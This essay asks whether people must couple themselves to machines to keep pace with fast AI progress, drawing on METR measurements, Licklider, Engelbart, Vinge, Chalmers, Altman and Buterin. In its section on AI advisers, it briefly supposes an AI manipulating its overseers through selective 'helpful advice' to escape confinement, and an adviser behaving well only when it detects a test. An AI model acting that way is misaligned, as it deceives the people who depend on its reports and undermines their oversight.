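# Coupling Humans to Machines as a Way to Keep Pace with a Fast-Changing World

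## What it means to couple people to machines

Coupling a person to a machine means joining them by a lasting link through which each continuously changes what the other does. The coupling can be weak, as with a phone that rearranges its owner's day, or strong, as with an array of electrodes in the brain. A hybrid system is one or more people and one or more machines that produce a result together. Some thinkers expect machine intelligence to change the world faster than an unaided person can follow, and argue that people will have to join themselves to machines gradually if they want to understand events and keep influencing them. Critics reply that people would slow any hybrid system down, so anyone who wanted speed would remove them from it.

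An adult reads a few hundred words a minute and will read at about the same rate next year, but the AI systems whose work she has to check or compete with improve within months.

### How fast the machines improve

The best-known measure of that improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate an agent's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every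 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, and at the fastest about seventeenfold.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily run unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing of the project. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times at every step of the calculation. The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed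 by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time horizon also varies by kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which a model must see and operate a computer screen. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

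The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated METR curve implies, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right that tidy test tasks make the models look more capable than they are. But agents are also improving quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For a reader whose own speed stays the same, a doubling in seven months poses the same problem as a doubling in three. Neither series measures how quickly life outside the laboratories changes, which depends as much on adoption as on capability.

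People working closely with machines may already be setting part of the pace that others have to keep up with. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, and Anthropic's researchers said they used the models mostly as assistants. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

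### What keeping pace can mean

Keeping pace can mean understanding what is happening, directing it, or being able to compete with machines that work alone. Even in ordinary cases, a person may do one of these without another. An investor may understand a market well enough to explain why a share fell, and still earn less than a trading program that acted on the news within a fraction of a second. She may also direct her investments without understanding them, by telling a fund manager to avoid arms makers and letting him use methods she could not follow. The owner of the trading program may beat the market without knowing why the program bought what it did.

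Understanding events, directing them and competing with machines require different things of a link between person and machine, so a device could succeed at one and fail at the others. A person can understand events a few days late and lose little, unless she had to act sooner. To direct events, she must learn of a choice while it is still open, and the machine must then carry out her decision. Competing is the hardest because the person and machine together must match what the machine would achieve without her, at a similar cost and speed, and that standard rises with every new model.

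### Degrees of coupling

Augmentation is the broader term for using tools, devices or changes to the body to increase what a person can do. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a range from external tools to systems that users experience as part of themselves. The stronger forms include the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain with a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. The order below roughly follows how far the link reaches into the person.

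| Degree | From person to machine | From machine to person | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional tool, such as a search engine | A query, when the person chooses | An answer | Everyday use |
| Constant assistant, such as a phone or a chatbot open all day | Requests, drafts, location, habits | Suggestions and reminders, many of them unprompted | Everyday use |
| One person directing many AI agents | Goals, permissions, corrections | Finished work, reports, questions | Routine in some AI companies |
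| Wearable sensors | Pulse, movement and gaze, with no deliberate act | Alerts, vibration, images laid over the view | On general sale |
| Implant that reads | Brain activity, which software turns into cursor movements or words | Only what the person sees and hears as usual | Trials with small numbers of patients |
| Implant that also writes | Brain activity | Electrical stimulation of the brain | Medical use in a few conditions, such as devices that detect and interrupt epileptic seizures |
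| Replacement of brain functions | Signals from the surrounding healthy tissue | The signals that the lost tissue would have sent | Early experiments; no device takes over a whole function |
| Uploading, the copying or transfer of a mind to a computer | In principle, everything in the brain that matters to the mind | Nothing, if no biological person remains | Hypothetical |

Using a tool occasionally barely counts as coupling, because the link ends whenever the person stops using the tool. At the other extreme, each human function that a machine replaces leaves less on the human side of the link, and uploading may leave nothing there to couple.

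Research has focused mostly on devices on or near the body. Villa and El Ali sorted fifteen years of papers from the field's main conference series by topic and found that the leading themes were touch feedback, wearable sensing, eye tracking, embodied interaction and sport. Existing implants are medical devices that restore movement, speech or sensation to people who have lost it. Surgeons do not offer them to healthy people who want to think faster.

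The degree of coupling that has grown most visibly in 2026 is the use of AI agents, which requires no surgery. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises OpenAI's data on its own staff. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least 4 agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. The agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked. A researcher who tried to follow all of it within an eight-hour day would have about ten seconds for each minute of agent work, so she has to sample it and know where errors are likely. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A person can therefore direct far more machine work than before while exchanging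 less with each machine, and the number of agents someone runs is a poor guide to how closely they are coupled to them.

### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea predates the machines that prompted the present debate. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a "very close coupling" between people and computers. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting them to comparable units and plotting graphs. A computer could do these tasks faster, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Licklider described people as flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices" and computers as fast but rigid, and he thought these differences made the partnership worth having.

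Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" but predicted a "fairly long interim" in which the two working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines could do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. That would leave about five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

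A computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so he proposed dividing its time among many users. OpenAI's researchers do the opposite and divide one person's attention among many machines, because the person is now the scarce resource.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, started from a worry much closer to today's, that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output while solutions were becoming more urgent. A person has limited senses and limited means of acting on the world, and can comprehend things only in small steps. Engelbart wanted to arrange those steps better, rather than enlarge them, by developing physical devices, language, working methods and training together. His example was an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" fetches data, redraws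 the view and works out that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart compared his augmented worker with the same worker unaided, which is the right test if the aim is to understand or direct. It does not show whether the architect could compete with a clerk that designed buildings on its own. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and later advocates of coupling made that comparison prominent.

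### Tools and partners

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) traces a lasting division in the field to these two texts. On this reading, researchers who follow Engelbart build tools, while those who follow Licklider build partners. A tool serves its user's purpose and doesn't change as the user learns to handle it. In what Tong calls co-adaptation, a partner also models what its user wants and changes its behaviour to suit, while its suggestions change how the user works.

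The historical contrast between Licklider and Engelbart is too neat. Licklider gave people the goals and the final judgement, and gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in tasks such as diagnosis and recognising what is relevant. That is far from the co-equal partnership Tong attributes to him. Engelbart expected new methods and training to change the user a good deal. The distinction is still useful because coupling in the full sense requires change in both directions, while a pure tool produces change in only one.

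People disagree about whether a machine partner is desirable. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work Tong reviews, rejects the idea of machines as teammates because it blurs responsibility, and prefers what he calls a supertool. He argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and stabilisation but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. The example works because the photographer can see at a glance whether she got the picture she wanted, but nobody can check forty-odd hours of agent work a day that quickly.

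### The outcomes to compare

Whether coupling would do what its advocates want depends on the person's role in the hybrid system. The natural test of her contribution is how much worse the results would be without her. She is integrated in a real sense if they would be much worse, but in name only if they would be the same, as with an official who approves every recommendation a program makes and has never had grounds to overrule one.

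Licklider already knew of an intermediate case. In some large control systems of the 1950s, the operators mainly did the work that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Their contribution lasted only until somebody automated the rest.

The test depends on what counts as a result. If a court that uses sentencing software removed its judge, the sentences might hardly change, but the defendant would lose someone with the authority to refuse the software's recommendation. Anyone who cares about directing events, rather than competing, will count that as a loss. That authority is worth much less if the judge lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

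The other two outcomes concern people outside the system. They are left behind if they survive, and perhaps live well, but no longer understand or influence what machines do. They are displaced if machines take over their role because they do it better, faster or more cheaply. A translator who loses her job to software may still vote and understand public affairs, so a person can be displaced from a job without being left behind.

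Integrating some people with machines can displace others. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trade was hypothetical, but the respondents are among the workers most closely coupled to machines anywhere.

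## The argument that people must be coupled to machines to keep up

Advocates of coupling rarely lay out their case step by step, and they want different things from it. Assembled from their writings, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will drive events faster than unaided people can follow.
2. Human biology improves too slowly to close the gap.
3. People who delegate to machines without following what the machines do lose their say over the results.
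4. Coupling can raise human understanding in steps, each useful enough to pay for itself.
5. Therefore people will couple themselves to machines, or should.

Each author leans on a different premise, so a fact that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

### Raising human intelligence first

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. That intelligence would speed up all further progress, including building still better minds, until people's existing models of the world stopped working, a point he called the singularity. He based the expected speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still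 would outpace people roughly as much as people outpace animals. Most of the essay depends on this claim that machines will outpace unaided people.

Vinge thought that a person with good enough tools might reach superhuman intelligence sooner than a computer on its own, and called this route intelligence amplification. He judged it "a much easier road" because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. People were also already doing it, mostly without noticing. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed modest projects: chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, decision software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it, and interfaces that freed people from their desks. Businesses were already paying for such interfaces, an early example of a step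 towards coupling that pays for itself.

Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer way to the singularity, but by the end of the essay he concluded only that amplifying human intelligence might give people more options. A reader of his draft had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that an amplified person would keep instincts formed when competition was deadly, so a machine built from scratch might turn out gentler. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors and were kind to the unaltered people they left behind, perhaps letting them appear to be the masters.

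In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued more firmly for integrating people with machines, by ruling out the alternatives. If machines became far more intelligent than people, he reasoned, people could be extinct, isolated from the machines, inferior to them or integrated with them. Extinction is undesirable, and isolation would be like a country shutting out progress made elsewhere. Inferiority might prove unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and it would make human lives less significant. That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. The argument depends on Chalmers's view that being the machines' peer is much better than being in their care. He admitted that inferiority might look more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.

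Chalmers thought that to match the speed of nonbiological systems in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological core altogether, by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it into a computer. Coupling a person to a machine would then be only a stage in the integration he described. He also allowed that enhancement might come after superhuman AI, perhaps because its designers had made it value human enhancement. In that case, people could not rely on coupling to keep control, because they would have needed benevolent AI before they were enhanced.

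### Rivalry and dependence

In *The Merge*, Sam Altman (2017), who now runs OpenAI, argued that two species that both want to dominate will fight, so people and machines should become one team. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He warned that if people failed to work out what a good merge looks like, their only role would be to start up digital intelligence before fading into a side branch of evolution. Comprehension plays almost no part in this version of the argument. Altman thought a merge could equally mean that everyone has electrodes in the brain or that everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot.

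Altman thought the merge had begun, because phones already told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. He said he found the algorithms very hard to resist and had been badly addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop. In each of these examples, people lost control as they became more coupled to machines. The examples are good evidence that people will accept coupling gradually, but they give little reason to think it will help people direct events. Hudson (2017) points out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman also assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. A merge would not prevent conflict with a machine that is not part of it. Altman has continued to describe the merge as gradual, and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his later remark that "the merge happens slowly".

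Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, worries that people might become dependent on AI and end up as its pets, even if it does no violence to anyone. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) proposes closer cooperation between people and computers to avoid this, with brain-computer interfaces as the natural first step. These would shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to find facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading, though Buterin concedes that the later stages "get weird". His argument depends most on the premise that people who hand things over to machines lose their say.

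In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin asked Buterin what would be so bad about a life without influence. Wiblin had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand took care of everything. Buterin answered that many people would rather live harshly as lions than peacefully as sheep, and gave the example of people who make tens of millions and don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. He granted that a minority of lions might be enough, since they would be the ones pursuing the vision. This is a fair defence of the prediction that some people will seek coupling, but it gives people who are content without influence no reason to do the same.

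### The bandwidth problem

The newest version of the argument focuses on the link between people and machines. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published on 2 October, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI is growing more capable while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it is not keeping up, partly because they still steer it through keyboards, screens and clicks. He calls this "the bandwidth problem". He distinguishes alignment-by-control, which constrains the machine from outside, from alignment-by-integration, which couples human values and intentions to it directly. He thinks control can work for the next few years but only integration will last, and that people have little time to set the terms before AI grows too powerful to steer.

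According to Pugnet, brain-computer interfaces would reveal the brain's architecture as a blueprint for AI, provide data from which AI could learn what people want, and increase the bandwidth between mind and machine. Only the increased bandwidth would help people keep pace. Recordings from a few thousand volunteers might in principle be enough to produce a better-behaved AI, but everyone else, without a device, would understand no more than before.

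Other enthusiasts for neurotechnology focus on training data. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, the neurotechnologist Thorsten Zander describes devices that read a person's mental state without any effort from the wearer. He calls the work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. If he is right, only the people who train AI need to wear sensors. Burns's talk, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, is closer to the aim of keeping pace. It examines whether interfaces could, within about five years, let people oversee advanced AI in real time and intervene faster.

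How humans would merge with machines remains vague. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav's response to Elon Musk, sketched ways interfaces might help with existing alignment methods and left clarifying the merge proposals to future work. A reader who had seen little writing on how a merge would happen later asked whether that work had appeared.

### Financial interests

Several of these advocates could profit if people believed them. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company whose lead investor is OpenAI, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Altman's Merge Labs*. Zander co-founded Zander Labs, which works on wearable brain sensors. Foresight Institute's *Saturnin Pugnet* describes Pugnet as a venture capitalist with a background in AI and neuroscience research. He manages a fund called Auspicious and, according to DLD's *Saturnin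 Pugnet*, founded the identity and cryptocurrency company Worldcoin with Altman. Altman and Pugnet, two of the most prominent advocates, are therefore business associates, so their agreement is weak evidence that they reached the same view independently.

Vinge and Chalmers wrote as academics, with no company to promote. Buterin's best-known interest, Ethereum, has no obvious stake in brain implants. It was worth about $450 billion when 80,000 Hours interviewed him. He said in that interview that when he recommends something, people around Ethereum carry on with whatever they were doing and relabel it as part of his vision. A company that sells headsets for some other purpose could easily use the argument about keeping up to relabel its product in the same way.

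### Whether unaided people must fall behind

There is good evidence that machines are improving quickly, but less evidence that they will make events move too fast for people to follow. In the 2024 interview, Buterin thought AI had advanced less over the previous year than in the year before, and he slightly lowered his estimate of the danger. METR's later measurements show the pace increasing from 2024 onwards. Even so, faster machines make events too fast for people only in some parts of life. A drug that a model designs in an afternoon still needs years of clinical trials, which leaves an unaided person plenty of time to read about it. But a cyberattack or a bank run can be over before that person has opened the first report.

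Human biology certainly changes slowly. Altman expects genetic enhancement, but an embryo edited today would not be an adult until the mid-2040s. However, people can understand more without biological change. They now grasp epidemics and economies far better than their ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have statistics, maps, schools and specialists. For this reason, Engelbart wanted to develop language, methods and training along with machines.

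People can also delegate without losing their say. The owner of a ship may know nothing of navigation and still decide where it goes. She keeps her authority because she can see whether the cargo arrived, can hire another captain, and will survive the loss of one voyage. Without these conditions, the premise becomes convincing. If the captain also writes the reports from the port, trains every other captain, and can sink the company with one mistake, the owner directs very little. Machines could end up in that position, particularly if people learn about the results of AI systems mainly through other AI systems. But then the remedy is to preserve independent evidence and the power to dismiss the machines, and it is far from obvious that coupling people more closely to them would provide either.

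### Whether a faster link would bring understanding

Buterin's change from seconds to milliseconds may save little time overall. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to put a question to a machine and 5 minutes to read the answer and think about it. Removing the 10 seconds would save her about 3% of the time. In general, if the link takes up a share *s* of the total time, a faster link can speed up the exchange by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). The possible gain is large when the link takes up most of the time, as when someone steers a robot arm, and small when thinking does.

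Buterin's point about mental effort is a better argument. Few writers look up every doubtful word in a dictionary, but writers do glance at the words a spelling checker underlines. If asking a machine became almost effortless, people might ask thousands of small questions that they now let pass, and understand more as a result. But a spelling checker needs only an ordinary screen, so the example supports better design at least as much as it supports electrodes.

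A device that sped up thinking itself would be far harder to build. In 1993, Vinge thought that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but that adding a new channel on top of the existing senses would be "vastly more intractable". Putting a grid of fast receivers into a fully formed brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote. He suggested that the grid might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos to find out. If so, the method would not help people who are already adults.

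Coupling people to machines might not be enough if it only makes their minds faster. Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Hal Finney raised a similar worry at the start of an email discussion to which Vinge also contributed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He offered an analogy he found attractive, in which posthumans stand as far above people as people stand above insects. The analogy suggests that people could no more understand such minds than insects can understand human society.

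The analogy is awkward for advocates of gradual coupling. An insect with an excellent connection to a bank's computer would still not understand a mortgage. If machines will be that far above people, modest improvements to the link would be useless, and only a transformation as complete as the one Chalmers described would be enough. If the gap is small enough that a person could follow the reasoning once somebody explained it well, she might not need a new device. Coupling is most useful between these extremes, where a person could not follow an explanation on a screen but could understand through a better connection, and advocates have yet to show that this middle range is large.

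Small steps raise a further difficulty, because keeping pace depends on relative speed. In the interview, Buterin observed that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power can stay the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth lets a small lead widen. He was comparing AIs with one another, but the same arithmetic applies to people and machines. Suppose the amount that a person needs to follow doubles each year, while better coupling lets her follow 20% more each year. After five years there is 32 times as much to follow and she can follow about 2.5 times as much, so her share has shrunk to about a thirteenth of what it was. The numbers are invented, and a person can understand an enormous event without following every part of it, but the example shows that improvements can each help and still not be enough to keep pace.

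A step that pays for itself doesn't have to increase understanding either. Buterin says one gain of the past 20 years is that people no longer need to worry about getting lost in a city. The gain is real, but drivers who follow satellite navigation can cross a city daily for years without learning its streets. People buy devices for convenience, income or amusement. Whether a device also helps them understand more depends on its design, and companies profit from designing for understanding only when customers want it.

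### Prediction and recommendation

The conclusion that people will couple themselves to machines needs different support from the conclusion that they should. The prediction holds if each step attracts enough buyers, even if they end up understanding less. The recommendation holds only if coupling achieves something worth having that people cannot get more safely in another way. The authors divide as follows:

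| Author | What the author predicts | What the author recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence by some route, if it is possible at all | Taking amplification seriously, with no promise of safety |
| Chalmers | Nothing firm; AI with no human basis may well come first | Integration, from human self-interest |
| Altman | A gradual merge that has already begun | A merge, with worldwide coordination |
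| Buterin | A risk that people become pets | Cooperation that starts with brain-computer interfaces |
| Pugnet | Permanent loss of influence if people miss the window | Integration before the window closes |

Altman makes the boldest prediction. His evidence from phones and feeds fits it, but would fit equally well if people were becoming extensions of systems they can't resist. The recommendations are weaker than they look in isolation, because they mostly compare coupling with extinction, helplessness or conflict. The comparison should also include at least two less drastic options.

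### AI advisers for unmodified people

An unmodified person could rely on an AI adviser that follows events and explains them to her. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote, in a passage Vinge quotes, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An adviser requires no surgery, and its user can switch it off. A clear explanation also shortens the slow part of the exchange, which is the time she spends reading and puzzling. Someone who consults such an adviser all day is already weakly coupled to it, so the two camps disagree about whether anyone needs a deeper link.

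The obvious problem with an AI adviser is trust. Arguing against confining a superhuman machine, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of her own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set her free. An AI adviser would be well placed to do the same by choosing which events to mention.

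People can check their advisers by putting the same question to advisers from competing companies, slipping in questions whose answers they know, and recording which predictions came true. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users attach corrections to misleading posts, because anyone can inspect its algorithm and nobody has built in one group's idea of the truth. He acknowledged that others find it insufficient so far. These checks would catch careless advisers and most biased ones, but they would be much less effective against several advisers that shared a blind spot, or against one that could behave well whenever it detected a possible test.

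Deeper coupling would still require the user to trust an AI. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI expects fast interfaces to depend on AI that interprets the user's intent from limited and noisy brain signals. The user would have difficulty checking that AI. She can reread advice on a screen, sleep on it or show it to a friend who knows the subject. It is hard to see how she could do any of this with a suggestion that felt almost like her own thought. For understanding events, advisers seem the better first choice, and advocates of implants need to explain what an implant would add.

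### Slowing the machines

People could also keep up by making the machines improve more slowly. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* supported this idea in July 2026, as did *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published that September. Amodei has a stake in the matter, because a slowdown would hurt his company if it complied and help it if its rivals slowed down more.

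Most advocates of coupling assume that this cannot work. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* objects that strict limits on AI would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion. It then offers the fusion of people and machines as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their collective grasp on the world.

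Vinge's argument works against a ban that some countries obey and others ignore. It is weaker against an agreement that lets each side check on the other, because then nobody has to hold back alone. Such checks have become more practical since 1993, now that the most capable models come from a few companies with data centres too large to hide. Governments would still have to inspect those buildings, but that is much less intrusive than watching what citizens do on their own computers. Altman's position is in tension with his call, in the same essay, for worldwide coordination to make the merge go well. Countries might find it easier to agree on how to use a technology than on restraint, but someone who thinks they can agree on its use can't simply assume that agreement on restraint is hopeless.

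People can also slow development without stopping it. Chalmers favoured integration but wanted to go slowly. He suggested building the first advanced systems so that they placed a strong negative value on creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next. He called the method far from foolproof but thought it might improve the odds.

People who want coupling may need the delay more than anyone else. Buterin reported that critics of his wider programme of defensive technology thought it suited someone who expects transformative AI in 50 years, but questioned its use to someone who expects it in five. Implants need years of surgical trials before healthy people can have them. If Pugnet is right that control will last only a few more years, coupling, his proposed remedy, will probably arrive too late unless someone slows AI development first.

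## The objection that competition would remove the human part

Even if brain implants or some better link arrive in time, a hybrid system would have to compete with machines that work alone. Critics think it would lose because of the person in it.

Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours. He asked whether a pure machine would fly from New York to London faster than a machine built around a bird that still did some of the work. The bird could contribute nothing useful, and its weight would slow the aircraft down. Wiblin expects the same of a human brain joined to advanced AI, because the brain barely changes and did not evolve to work with machines. He added that the pressures that push companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to remove the human.

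Buterin had already accepted much of this objection. Part of his argument for merging was that, wherever competition remains, the side that hands all its decisions to machines will win. If so, that side would beat a hybrid in which a person still makes some of the decisions, as well as people who stay separate from their machines.

A second analogy comes from *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would have managed to build one before the car, or at about the same time,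 even with a twenty-year head start.

### Arriving too late and getting in the way

The horse analogy illustrates a claim about timing, that AI will arrive before people can be augmented enough to match it. The bird analogy illustrates the claim that the human part will always hold the machine back. Wiblin believes both claims but treats them as separate. In 2024 he thought that very dangerous AI might come within five or ten years, and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer.

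The timing claim counts against implants, but not against directing AI agents from a laptop, which researchers already do. A long enough pause in AI development would also remove the timing problem for implants. Neither point rebuts the permanent claim. If the bird analogy is right, pausing until surgeons had perfected the implants would only delay the hybrids' defeat.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make the permanent claim. They ask what use it would be to control ten computers by thought if an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They also worry that partial discoveries about how the brain stores knowledge might help AI researchers before they helped anyone build a better implant. If Anyone Builds It still recommends making people smarter, in the hope that smarter people could find a way out of the danger. They reject augmentation as a way to compete with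 superhuman machines, but value it as a way to understand the problem and direct what happens next.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave more detailed reasons for doubting implants in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the health risks, the difficulty of moving information better than the eyes and hands already do, and the likelihood that other parts of the brain would still slow thinking down. People also could not download knowledge directly from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

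Bostrom argues that feeding more data into the brain would hardly speed up thought unless the parts that make sense of the data also improved, and those parts are most of the brain. A device that replaced them all would itself be a human-level AI, he argues, and could be housed in a metal case as easily as in a skull. Better surgery would reduce the health risks but would not answer this argument.

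The argument is convincing against implants as a route to superintelligence, which was Bostrom's question. As niplav points out, Bostrom does not discuss in the chapter whether a hybrid of person and machine would be easier to align with human values. A device that improved only one weak point, such as how many things a person can hold in mind, might help her oversee a machine but leave her much too slow to compete with it.

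### What it costs to wait for a person

The bird analogy depends on the person being a burden, and a simple example shows how large that burden would be. Suppose a job used to take people 1,000 hours. A person still does the 10% that calls for her judgement, and machines do the rest 100 times faster. Her part takes 100 hours and theirs takes 9, so the hybrid finishes in 109 hours, about 9.2 times as fast as people alone. Machines doing the whole job at that speed would finish in 10 hours.

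If a person keeps the work that took a share *h* of the original time and machines do the rest *k* times as fast, the hybrid works 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times as fast as the unaided person. This speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machines become.

| Person's share of the original time | Her hours in a 1,000-hour job | Hybrid's speed-up when machines are 100 times faster | Hybrid's speed-up when machines are 10,000 times faster |
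|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91 | 909 |
| None (machine only) | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

A hundredfold improvement in the machines barely helps the hybrid in the top row. To benefit much from better machines, the hybrid has to reduce the person's share. At 0.1%, it comes within a tenth of the speed of a machine that is 100 times faster than people, but the person then has one hour for a job that once took half a working year. She can read a summary and approve or reject the result, but she probably could not follow how the machines reached it. To stay equally close to a machine that is 10,000 times faster than people, she would have to finish her part in 36 seconds.

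These figures depend on several assumptions, including that the machines stand idle while the person thinks. They could work on other jobs in the meantime, as the computers in Licklider's time-sharing scheme would have done, and an organisation with enough work and enough people could keep all the machines busy. Each job would still take as long to finish, which matters far more in a cyberattack than in the design of a park bench. Where nobody needs to be first, the person's wage may matter more than the delay.

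The calculation also assumes that everything in the job can go faster. If half of the original time went on a laboratory experiment that nobody can speed up, and machines were 100 times faster at the rest of the work, the machine-only system would be about twice as fast as the original team and the hybrid about 1.7 times as fast. The hybrid would then take only a fifth longer than the machine-only system, instead of eleven times as long. People will therefore find it easier to keep a place in work that has to wait for crops, patients or building sites than in work done entirely on computers.

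Most importantly, the machine has to be able to do the person's part. If it cannot, the machine-only system will not finish the job, however fast it is. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one reader argued similarly that people with AI would always beat AI alone, because people would fill large gaps in the AI's abilities. Another had already objected that most of the intelligence in such a team would come from the AI. Both can be right for a while, but the team has an advantage only as long as the gaps remain.

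### When a slower system is worth having

A person who slows the work down can still be worth keeping if she improves it enough. If machines are 100 times faster than she is and she does 10% of each job, the machine-only system finishes about eleven jobs for each one the hybrid finishes. If only output counts, each of the hybrid's jobs then has to be worth about eleven times as much. Against machines 10,000 times faster, each has to be worth about a thousand times as much, and few customers would pay that much more for slightly better prose.

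Preventing disasters can justify much longer delays. Suppose each finished job earns $1, a serious mistake costs $10,000, and the person catches every serious mistake. If the machine working alone makes one such mistake in every thousand jobs, it loses $9 per job on average, and working faster only increases the losses, so the hybrid does far better. With machines 100 times faster, the machine alone does better once serious mistakes become rarer than about one in 11,000 jobs. The person is still as good at her work as before, but the machine has become reliable enough that its speed outweighs the losses she prevents.

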